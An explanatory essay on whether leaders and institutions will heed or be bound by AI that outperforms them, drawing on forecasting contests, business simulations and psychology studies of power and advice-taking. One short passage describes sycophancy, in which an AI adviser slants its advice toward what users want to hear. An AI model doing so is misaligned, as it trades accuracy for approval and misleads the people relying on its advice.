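# Whether leaders and institutions will accept advice or constraints from AI that outperforms them

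## What would it mean for a leader to accept advice or constraints from AI?

Presidents, ministers and company executives get forecasts, estimates and recommendations from advisers, and they make decisions within limits set by laws, courts, legislatures and boards. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now both advise and constrain them. A chatbot can forecast an election or find flaws in a draft budget. When a government uses the same kind of system to run payments or draft orders, the system may also refuse certain instructions.

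Advice is a recommendation or estimate that a decision-maker can ignore, while a constraint is a limit they cannot lift alone. The distinction is useful because a leader can welcome one and resist the other.

AI systems already match or beat people at some of the judgements leaders depend on. A common view is that this will change little at the top, because powerful people will not accept correction from a machine and their institutions have their own reasons to ignore it. The view has no standard statement or obvious author, but appears piecemeal in interviews, columns and blog posts. It usually conflates two claims that could be true or false independently.

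### Ego and incentives

The closest thing to an original source for the claim about ego is a remark by Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his work on human judgement. Lisa Burrell heard it at a conference and recalled it in *Artificial Intelligence Brings Out the Worst and the Best in Us* (2018), a column for MIT Sloan Management Review. Kahneman suggested that as AI gets better at making decisions, organisations will need less human judgement, and that leaders will resist using AI for their biggest decisions because this threatens the power structure. Burrell also cited the wish to "keep calling the shots and preserve our status". A blunter opinion piece in the South China Morning Post raises the possibility that people who say they fear AI really fear that it will make human intelligence look deficient.

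Kahneman later explained why senior people in particular would mind. In Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022), he observed that companies rely on experienced executives to judge complicated business proposals, and that these executives owe their pay and position to the expectation that they will judge well. Software that judges proposals as well or better, which he expected in a decade or two, would remove the justification for that pay and position.

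In its strongest form, the ego claim implies that leaders will resist AI more as it improves, because a machine that is right when the boss is wrong is evidence against the boss's judgment. Resistance should then rise with the quality of the advice and the importance of the decision, which is where good advice would help most. But this is a prediction from a distinguished psychologist, and Burrell believed it because it "rang true". Neither of them pointed to a study of leaders turning down good AI advice.

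Leaders can have an incentive to resist accurate forecasts even if they aren't vain. Robin Hanson, an economist who pioneered the design of prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events, so that the prices serve as forecasts), made this argument before today's AI existed. His post *Heads In The Sand* discusses a newspaper article in which he argued that companies and governments already have much of what they need to forecast better. He thinks they hold back because accurate forecasts make managers, chief executives and officials accountable in ways that many of them do not want. When a project fails, its manager likes to say that nobody could have foreseen it. The manager can't use that excuse if a public record shows that the forecast gave a high chance of failure all along. Even a modest official who privately agrees with an AI's warning would therefore prefer that no record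 of it existed.

Hanson's *Fail Faster* says, however, that bosses do not want to be too obvious about silencing signs of failure, and find it hard to silence those that have become standard, such as cost accounting. So the incentive to ignore AI may be strongest before its use becomes routine.

Carl Shulman, who studies the social effects of advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same publicity. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can), he imagines AI advisers whose reliability everyone accepts and whose recommendations everyone can see. Ignoring them could end a politician's career, while citing them would help deflect blame for an unpopular choice. The two disagree because Shulman assumes a trusted public record will exist, while Hanson gives a reason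 why the people best placed to create one might not.

The two claims also predict different behaviour. If the problem is ego, a leader would resent being corrected even in a private chat. If the problem is incentives, the same leader would willingly consult AI in private but object to logs, published forecasts and any rule requiring leaders to explain themselves. Gentler correction might help if the problem is ego, but not if it is incentives.

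### The hope at stake

The claim matters because some people expect a good deal from AI advisers. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision-analysis software, sets out one version of the hope in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). An "AI intellectual", in his usage, is software that does high-level strategic analysis and makes complex judgements at the level of a good human analyst, consultant or public thinker. He thinks people could build useful ones with existing technology, and that the systems could earn trust through a record of verifiable performance. Among the questions he would put to them are which public companies would do best to fire their chief executives, and what measures would better show how competent business and political leaders are. (It is hard to think of questions that those leaders would less like to see answered.)

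Gooen doubts that executives are hard to beat at strategy. He writes that most of them spend less than 20% of their time on it and probably rose through many other skills. He gives no source for the figure. If he is right, many important people would be fairly easy to help or outperform.

In the post, Gooen says he thinks major decisions often go wrong because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness more than lack of intelligence. Often somebody was already recommending the right move and being ignored, so he concedes that one more voice, even a very good one, would not help much. Forecasts that bear directly on a decision are often ignored too. He also suspects that people who overrate their own judgement will dismiss AI that disagrees with them. He therefore expects trust to grow slowly and the early benefits to be modest. A reader objected that strategic advice is hard to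 test, so people might never gain enough confidence to use it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult, but replied that most humans deserve the same suspicion and that most prominent humans would refuse to be tested.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also proposes using AI to improve decisions but gives less attention to whether leaders will listen. It recommends AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and negotiation tools, and answers objections about duplicated effort, faster progress on dangerous AI and deliberate misuse, but not the objection that leaders may ignore the advice. Yet its opening examples of bad decisions include institutions that had climate scientists' advice and ignored it for decades. The profile does acknowledge that people sometimes know about a problem and still fail to act, and it offers coordination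 tools for such cases. These might help where the obstacle is mutual distrust, but would help less where a leader finds the answer humiliating.

### Four degrees of acceptance

"Accepting" AI can mean at least four things, and they ask progressively more of a leader.

1. Consulting an AI. The leader asks, then does as he or she likes with the answer. Kevin Newsom, a United States appeals judge, has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes, as Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report.
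2. Changing one's mind because of it. A finance minister who meant to cut fuel duty in the spring reads an AI forecast of the lost revenue and postpones the cut, which she would not otherwise have done.
3. Having to justify an override, meaning a decision that departs from what the algorithm recommended. A research council may fund a project that the AI ranked near the bottom, but its chair must publish the reasons.
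4. Being unable to override. The software that releases public money refuses any payment that the legislature has not approved, and the president cannot switch the refusal off alone.

The judge and the finance minister receive advice, while the president faces a constraint. The research council is in between, because it can ignore the AI, but doing so takes time and exposes it to criticism.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Consulting, for example, is hard to observe. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge can consult AI without asking anyone and may have no duty to disclose it, so outsiders will struggle to count the consultations, let alone trace their influence. People also don't always consult AI to find out whether they are wrong. *Project ideas*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that people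 will ask their AI assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible, some of which may be correct. Someone who did that could consult AI often without ever changing their mind about those views.

Changing one's mind is easier to study, because researchers can compare a person's estimates before and after advice. Laboratory experiments on power and advice typically work this way. But participants can usually ignore the adviser without consequence, so we can learn little from these experiments about a rule that requires officials to give written reasons for rejecting an AI's advice. Such a rule can change decisions without changing minds, since an official who thinks the AI is wrong may follow its advice to avoid writing the explanation. The rule can also fail with people who take advice well. A minister who readily revises her forecasts in private might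 still hate explaining herself to an auditor.

A leader who cannot override an AI accepts its constraints once, when she agrees to the arrangement or inherits it. After that, her opinion of any particular refusal hardly matters. She might have agreed for reasons unrelated to the AI's judgement, for instance because the limit will also bind her successor. A leader who loves advice may also reject limits outright. Kahneman told Bloomberg Línea that better decision procedures would probably take hold somewhat below the top of a company, because the people at the top want to make their own decisions without being bound by procedures. Someone with that objection could still consult an AI all day. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* similarly concedes that round-the-clock monitoring of key decision-makers could be valuable but that few of them would consent to it. Whether governments will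 accept AI that refuses orders therefore needs separate evidence from whether leaders will take AI advice.

### Too little deference, and too much

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring human judgement to an algorithm that one knows performs better. A general who distrusts an untested system is being careful rather than showing algorithm aversion, because the general doesn't know that the system performs better. "Algorithm appreciation" means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. An executive can show both if she trusts an algorithm more than a colleague but trusts herself most, even though she knows the algorithm performs better than she does.

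Automation bias is the error of following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A minister with this bias would look open to AI advice until the AI made a mistake that her staff spotted and she followed its advice anyway.

Sycophancy, by contrast, is a fault in the adviser. It is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, which makes its advice easy to accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of sycophancy in which the AI is better informed than the user and its objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. The AI therefore has an incentive to slant its messages towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users can anticipate the slant and correct for it, but they still learn less because the messages respond less to the facts.

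### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates there is a standard measure of how far somebody moves. Researchers ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. Then:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it whole.

Suppose a health minister expects an outbreak to put 200 people in hospital next week. An AI forecasts 100, and the minister revises her estimate to 170. She has moved 30 of the 100 people separating the two forecasts, so she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.3. If the AI was right, her estimate is still off by 70. If she had averaged the two figures, she would have said 150 and been off by 50.

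*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) explains that averaging is the usual benchmark because the average usually beats a single estimate when the estimates are independent and the advice is well-intentioned. A weight of 0.5 on the advice is thus a sensible default for someone who has no idea which estimate is better.

If the minister already agrees with the AI, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, notes. If the advice is close to her first estimate, the weight can be extreme. For example, a first estimate of 200, advice of 198 and a final estimate of 195 give a weight of 2.5. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice.

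Averages over many decisions can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. The mean weight on advice is 0.3, the same as the health minister's, though this person never compromises. If this were a real leader, we would want to know which decisions made up the 30%.

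The weight also describes only beliefs, while a decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well. The minister might fully accept the forecast of 100 patients and still reserve 170 beds, because a shortage kills people and an empty bed only costs money. Anyone who saw only the number of beds would wrongly conclude that she had discounted the AI's forecast.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a way to infer how precise people think an adviser is from the weight they give the advice. If someone blends their own estimate with the adviser's in fixed proportions, giving the advice a weight of w, then w / (1 − w) is the precision they ascribe to the advice relative to that of their own estimate. Precision here is the inverse of the variance of the errors. A weight of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, or equal precision. The minister's weight of 0.3 gives about 0.43, so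 she is treating the AI as less than half as precise as herself.

Nobody can say whether the minister gave the AI's forecast too much or too little weight without knowing how accurate she and the AI each are on forecasts of that kind. Suppose both sets of errors are unbiased and independent. If the AI's typical error is half the size of hers, its precision is four times hers and the right weight is 0.8, which would have brought her to 120, so her 0.3 was too low. If her typical error is half the size of the AI's, the right weight is 0.2, and her 0.3 was too high.

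## Which of a leader's decisions has AI been shown to make better?

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of predicting how people will behave, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone puts a few recorded facts into a fixed formula and accepts the answer. The formulas were simple, and they generally matched or beat the experts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly found the same.

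William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of these studies in 2000 and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to University of Minnesota lecture notes on their paper, the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. The formulas therefore rarely did worse than the experts, but they did better in fewer than half of the studies.

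The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference to the formula's lead, which weakens the case for deferring to people because they are senior. The lead was larger when the experts had interviewed the person (an effect size of 0.2, against 0.07 without an interview). That gives a president reason to doubt his impression of a rival he has met, though rivals may be harder to predict with a formula than patients or parolees. However, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease rarely did better than doctors' own judgement.

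### Forecasting world events

Each of Meehl's formulas answered one question, and building it required records of many similar cases. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can attempt almost any written question, including whether a government will fall by June. The usual human standard for forecasting questions like this one is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

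The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) gives results from a continuing test with two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. A system from the company Cassi AI has since become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

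Parity here means that the institute cannot tell the two apart statistically. In the overall comparison, the p-value for Cassi's system is 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. That is very little evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove that they are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how well they would do on today's questions. It plans to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

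The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a more direct contest in the first months of 2026. Ten of its Pro forecasters, chosen for their records, competed on 99 questions against a team of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Pros led by 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be luck (p = 0.247). On a yes/no question, the Pros' lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the true outcome divided by the probability the bots gave it. The Pros would lead by 1.25 points if the bots always gave the true outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20 points, equivalent to the bots giving it about 18% less probability.

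In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions, which included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, all resolved within about four months. The human entrants were self-selected and not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests. But the forecaster, who wrote a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best humans, now thinks they are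 close.

These live contests are more trustworthy than several earlier papers that tested models on questions whose answers were already known. Information about the answers can leak into those tests, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting claims.

None of these comparisons tested AI against presidents or chief executives, but most leaders would probably do worse than the AI. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as regular forecasters were about events 60 days away. A leader who forecasts like a regular forecaster would be well behind an AI that matches superforecasters, unless the leader has inside information, as a president does when she has privately decided to sign a treaty.

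But leaders usually need to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions about a year before the post, and that the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the post thought AIs still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

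Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader. For example, an AI might correctly forecast that unemployment will be higher if the central bank cuts interest rates in March. But the bank would probably cut rates because the economy was already weakening, so the forecast would not mean that the cut itself raises unemployment. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

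### Picking ventures and running companies

The clearest sign that AI can beat managers at something like strategy comes from crowdfunding. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a working draft, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked LLMs, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to compare 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter and say which would raise more. The projects were still raising money, so the models could not have memorised the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one, and it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The humans' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the strongest human got about 60% of pairs right. Teams of humans and AI did no better than the best model alone.

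The gap is large, but all the comparisons depend on the same 30 outcomes. The researchers recruited the managers online and had them judge strangers' projects, not their own companies. Predicting which gadget the public will pay for is a real business skill, but it is only part of a chief executive's job, which includes running the company that makes the gadget.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment in which 344 people, and then GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, ran a company in a game that simulated the American car industry. Each round stood for a financial year, and players tried to maximise the company's market value for as long as they could before a virtual board fired them. GPT-4o did better than the top human players on nearly every measure, including market share and profitability, but the board fired it sooner than it fired the top students.

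The researchers explained why in a Harvard Business Review article, which The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs?* (2024) reposts. The game included sudden shocks, such as the market collapse during Covid-19. The students avoided rigid contracts, kept inventory risks low and grew cautiously. GPT-4o had a run of early successes and kept maximising growth and profit until a shock hit. The experienced executives made the same mistake, and heise online's *AI as boss* notes that the board fired them, like GPT-4o, sooner than the students. The game therefore gives little reason to prefer a human executive to GPT-4o. It also gives little reason to prefer GPT-4o, since the researchers compared it with only two students and two executives, in a game that their own start-up had built.

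Newer models have done poorly in longer simulations. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave AI models a fictional software company with $1 million in cash to run for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought advertising, negotiated with corporate customers and had to work out from patchy data whether those customers were happy. Many went bankrupt. Even in their best runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and a program that followed fixed rules beat all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became passive once it had built up some cash, and lost every customer partway through.

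The fixed rules do not show how a human would have done. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) compares models with humans in a simulation of a chief financial officer's job. Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years' experience and one with more than 14, kept the company alive in every run and reached a score of $152.2 million. The best model scored $78.8 million, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of the models' runs. Two people are a tiny sample, but the gap is very wide. A similar benchmark, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), has no human comparison yet but lists one as future work.

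AI has looked much better in a simulated boardroom. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of chatbots. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards under eight headings, including decision quality and use of facts, and the chatbots scored higher on almost all of them. The assessors complained that the humans "hesitated and circled around options" and had barely engaged with the papers they were given beforehand, while the chatbots cited figures and agreed on next steps. They mainly criticized the AI board for handling the interpersonal side of governance badly. INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, describes AI boards as useful planning tools, not replacements for human ones.

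These ratings measure how well the boards ran a meeting, not whose decisions would have made more money. A board that has read its papers and sets out a clear plan will impress assessors even if the plan is bad. The researchers had also framed the problems for the simulations in advance, whereas in a real company somebody has to notice that there is a problem for the board to discuss. The BCG Henderson Institute, a think tank within a consulting firm, points out that executives face shifting problems that nobody has framed for them, often with poor data.

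### Why strategic advice is hard to score

Suppose a prime minister wants to know whether an AI adviser forecasts better than she does. Both give probabilities for a series of events, and an official scores each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that happened has an error of 0.3 and scores 0.09. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Over time, the AI averages 0.15 and the prime minister 0.20.

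The difference between their scores varies from one forecast to the next. Say its standard deviation is 0.25. After n independent forecasts, the standard error of the average difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is 0.25/√n. A common test is whether the gap is at least two standard errors:

0.05 = 2 × 0.25/√n, so √n = 10 and n = 100.

She therefore needs about 100 scored forecasts. Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance, and she would need roughly 200 forecasts for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. If the AI's true advantage were half as large, she would need 400 forecasts instead of 100. Ten forecasts about the same war would count for fewer than ten, because they would tend to be right or wrong together. In the Metaculus contest, judging by the spread of its scores, a lead of 1.25 points would need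 about 850 questions to reach two standard errors.

Nobody can collect that many comparable wars. A prime minister who made five major decisions a year would take 20 years to make 100, and the AI she started with would be obsolete long before then.

Outcomes can also take years to arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting AI for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in America will halve by 2040. The AI took five minutes and answered 7%. A health minister deciding whether to fund research on colds might find that estimate useful, but nobody can fully check it for more than a decade.

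Advice about what to do is also hard to evaluate because following it hides how the alternative would have turned out. If a board abandons a merger on an AI's advice, it never finds out how the merged company would have performed. Even if the company prospers, the chief executive who wanted the deal can say it would have prospered more with the merger. People often disagree about what counts as success. A pension reform might save a great deal of money but bring down the government that passed it, and a better forecast can't settle which of those matters more.

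Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* proposes partial tests of strategic skill. Researchers could have an AI predict what particular experts would conclude about a strategic question after deliberating, have it play games such as Civilization 5, or check its arguments for consistency. These tests would help identify bad advisers. But an AI that predicts the experts' conclusions perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes, and a real opponent doesn't have to obey the rules of a game.

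An AI with a good forecasting record could also give bad advice because of skewed source material. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's 2026 snap election in which researchers asked AI models to recommend parties to 36,300 invented voters. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held similar positions. A likely reason is that the party's newspaper is free online, while major Japanese newspapers block AI companies from collecting their articles. The models often classified the party's site as independent journalism. A foreign minister who asked about a country with little free press might get similarly skewed advice and have no easy way to notice.

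### Which decisions the evidence covers

The premise that AI outperforms the leader is strongest for decisions that depend on forecasting public events over the next few months. A finance minister choosing an oil price for the budget, or a foreign ministry deciding whether to move staff out before a disputed election, can probably get a better forecast from a good AI system than from their own senior people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The minister still has to decide how much risk to take. The premise is also fairly safe for repeated judgements with good records, such as which tax returns to audit, where a simple formula may be enough.

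It is plausible that AI improves choices between investment proposals, though the evidence is one tournament with 30 projects. It is also plausible that AI improves estimates of what a policy will do over the next year, but its weakness on conditional questions is a reason for caution. The 2026 simulations suggest that AI does not improve the month-to-month running of an organisation.

No one has tested whether AI makes better decisions than leaders about invasions, large mergers or constitutional reforms. It may already be better than most leaders at some of these. A president who rejects an AI's advice about an invasion can therefore claim to be careful. A minister has much less of an excuse for repeatedly overruling a well-tested oil price forecast without any information that the AI lacks.

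## Does power make people less willing to be corrected?

A minister who keeps overruling a well-tested oil price forecast may hate being corrected, or she may overestimate her own forecasting skill. Psychology experiments help separate these explanations. The experiments below predate today's chatbots, and nearly all the advice in them came from people, so they are better evidence about correction in general than about AI.

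### Power and overconfidence

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) ran four studies for *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*. In Study 1, they surveyed 208 incoming business students, most of whom still had full-time jobs. The students rated their power at work, such as their say over pay and hiring, and their confidence in their own judgement. About four colleagues of each student then rated how open the student was to reconsidering decisions.

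People with more power were more confident. The standardised coefficient (β) was 0.40, meaning that someone one standard deviation higher in power was 0.40 standard deviations higher in confidence. The link between power and taking advice was much weaker, with a β of −0.12, or a drop of about 0.06 points on the colleagues' six-point scale. The researchers adjusted that estimate for gender, how long the colleagues had worked with the person and whether they thought him or her a good leader. Without those adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

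The colleagues' ratings also suggest that taking advice doesn't have to make a leader look weak. Colleagues tended to rate people as better leaders when they considered them more open to advice (a correlation of 0.57), though this may be partly because people who like a colleague rate that person highly on everything.

In Study 2, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. They then saw what they believed were another student's estimates and could revise their own. This advice was the correct answer, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, though the students didn't know that. Their own first guesses were off by about $9,000 on average. Students who described themselves as powerful in their relationships with others gave the advice less weight (β = −0.32).

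Neither study shows that power causes people to ignore advice, since confident people may both rise to power and ignore advice. In Study 3, See and colleagues therefore tried to change how powerful people felt. They had 254 adults estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Some participants then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their meals over the past three days. All of them then saw estimates supposedly made by another person, which were again correct, and gave their final answers.

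People who wrote about having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The people who felt powerful were also more confident in their first estimates, but these estimates were no more accurate than those of people who wrote about lacking power.

In Study 4, 126 undergraduates estimated tuition fees again, but this time the advice came from real students and was sometimes bad, so the researchers could check whether ignoring it did any harm. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19 and the low-power group 0.25. The high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the low-power group, but that gap could plausibly be chance (p = 0.086). There is better evidence that the high-power group lost more accuracy by not always averaging its estimates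 with the adviser's. Its error was $1,542 larger than averaging would have produced, compared with $498 for the low-power group (p = 0.013).

See and colleagues argue that power makes people more confident in their own estimates, and that this confidence leads them to give advice less weight. If people weight estimates by how precise they think each one is, a weight of 0.28 on advice implies that they consider the adviser about 39% as precise as themselves, and a weight of 0.19 implies about 23%. Confidence doesn't explain the whole effect of power, since adjusting for it roughly halved the effect in Study 4 but barely changed it in Study 3.

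The effect is also small compared with people's ordinary reluctance to take advice. Even the people who wrote about their meals gave the advice only about half the weight that simple averaging would have. Suppose a finance minister expects a deficit of 100 billion and an AI correctly forecasts 60 billion. She would revise her forecast to about 90 billion if she used the 0.26 weight from the group that wrote about meals, and to about 92 billion if she used the high-power group's 0.19. Either forecast would be about 30 billion too high, and feeling powerful would account for only a little of the error.

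These studies measured overconfidence, which is different from hurt pride. An overconfident president rejects the AI's forecast because he believes it is wrong, while a proud one may reject it even though he suspects it is right. A record comparing the accuracy of his past forecasts with the AI's might change the overconfident president's mind but only anger the proud one.

After giving their final answers in Study 2, the students rated how proud, embarrassed, frustrated and so on they felt. None of these feelings was significantly related to how much advice they had taken, so the result doesn't support the idea that the powerful ignored advice because it hurt their pride. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only 63 students and a bad guess about tuition fees is not very humiliating.

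### Rivalry with expert advisers

In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), Tost, Gino and Larrick proposed a mechanism closer to what people usually mean by ego. Expertise gives an adviser a kind of power, because the person being advised depends on it. The researchers therefore expected powerful people to treat an expert as a rival, and to become more confident and less willing to listen while trying to prove themselves right.

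In their third experiment, 199 students guessed people's weight from photographs after a writing exercise like the one See and colleagues used. The researchers told some of the students that the adviser had been among the top 5% in an earlier session, and the others that the adviser had been average. Students who had written about lacking power completely ignored the average adviser in 31.0% of their judgements and the expert in only 6.7%. Students who had written about having power ignored the average adviser 53.3% of the time and the expert 56.0% of the time.

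The students then rated how much they would enjoy competing against an opponent and how important it was to keep score in games. Among those with an expert adviser, the high-power group averaged 5.70 out of 7 and the low-power group 4.32. Among those with an average adviser, power made no significant difference.

The fourth experiment tested whether people who feel powerful take more advice when they expect to cooperate with their adviser. All 202 participants wrote about having power, and the researchers told them that they would later either compete or cooperate with their adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored experts in 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. Those who expected to cooperate also felt less sure of their own estimates when the adviser was an expert. If the same holds for AI, a president might listen more to a system that his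 own staff use to help him than to one that an auditor uses to check him.

However, this paper calls for particular caution because investigators at Harvard concluded that one of its authors, Francesca Gino, committed research misconduct in four other papers. The university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies committing fraud. Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who collected the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments on power and advice. The site publishes the co-authors' answers without vetting them, so the entry is neither an accusation nor a check of the data. It is unclear whether anyone has independently checked the data.

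The size of the effects is also a reason for caution. In their second experiment, Tost and colleagues also had people estimate the value of jars of coins after writing about power. The low-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.63 and the high-power group 0.14. This 0.49 gap is more than five times the gap in See and colleagues' Study 3, which used a similar exercise and task. Differences in the participants and the payments for accuracy might explain some of this. Still, See and colleagues' figures are the safer guide to how much a feeling of power matters.

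### Leaders who fear losing their position

Whether a powerful person is secure may matter more than the power itself. In her doctoral dissertation at BI Norwegian Business School, *The Inevitable Thucydides's Trap?*, Seljeseth (2018) describes three experiments in which she and her colleagues gave students a leadership role instead of asking them to remember having power.

The first experiment had 179 usable participants, who estimated how many peas were in a glass. The researchers then told some of them that they would lead a subordinate in a later task and decide how to divide the reward money. Half of these leaders would keep the role whatever happened. The others would lose it to a subordinate who did better in the next round of estimates. A control group expected to work with a partner as equals.

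In the next round, everyone saw advice from an earlier participant. The secure leaders gave it a weight of 0.34, the insecure leaders 0.24, and the control group, who had no power over their partner, 0.28. The secure leaders took no less advice than the control group, and may have taken slightly more. The insecure leaders took significantly less than the secure ones (p = 0.03), though the overall test across the three groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

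The second experiment, with 127 students, described the advisers in the same way as Tost and colleagues had. Secure leaders gave a top-5% adviser a weight of 0.42 and an average one 0.25. Insecure leaders gave them nearly equal weight (0.30 and 0.28). The evidence that the two groups of leaders differed in this way was weak (p = 0.08), but if they did, power doesn't by itself stop people from noticing who is an expert.

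Seljeseth's explanation is that a leader who visibly takes advice may seem less competent than the adviser, and a leader whose position is shaky can't risk that. BI Norwegian Business School's *Why some leaders find it so difficult to listen to advice* (2019) quotes her on the paradox that the leaders with most to gain from advice are less prepared to take it. If she is right, a dictator who fears a coup would be worse at taking advice than a prime minister with a safe majority, even though the dictator has more power.

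Seljeseth also surveyed real leaders and their subordinates three times. When leaders felt that their position was under threat, their subordinates were more likely to think that speaking up was futile. This seemed to be because the leaders had a low opinion of their subordinates' competence, not because they doubted their goodwill. The study was not an experiment, so incompetent subordinates might have made some leaders feel insecure.

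Leaders also differ in how they think about their power. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, studied managers, other powerful professionals, and people they had assigned to a powerful role. Those who saw power mainly as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. They did so because they thought advice was more valuable. Lower confidence wasn't part of the reason, though the researchers had expected it to be. So a president could be very sure of himself and still listen to an AI because he thought the job required it.

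### When the adviser is a machine

Seljeseth's third experiment compared advice attributed to a person with advice attributed to an algorithm. 198 students looked at four weeks of share prices for each of four Norwegian companies and predicted the price a week later. They were all then shown the correct answers, presented as advice. The researchers said that the advice came either from a person who had been in the top 5% or from a computer algorithm.

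| Leader's position | Weight on the human expert's advice | Weight on the algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Insecure | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Insecure leaders gave the algorithm much more weight than the human expert, while secure leaders treated the two about equally. This is nearly the opposite of the common claim that people in power won't accept correction from a machine. Seljeseth reasons that following an algorithm doesn't mean giving way to a rival, because it isn't competing for anyone's job.

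The rivalry explanation fits the two experiments better than the idea that the insecure leaders badly needed accurate answers to keep their position and thought an algorithm would be good at predicting share prices. If they had only wanted the most accurate adviser, they should also have preferred the expert to the average adviser in the second experiment, and they didn't. But the rivalry explanation depends on comparing different tasks and small groups of students.

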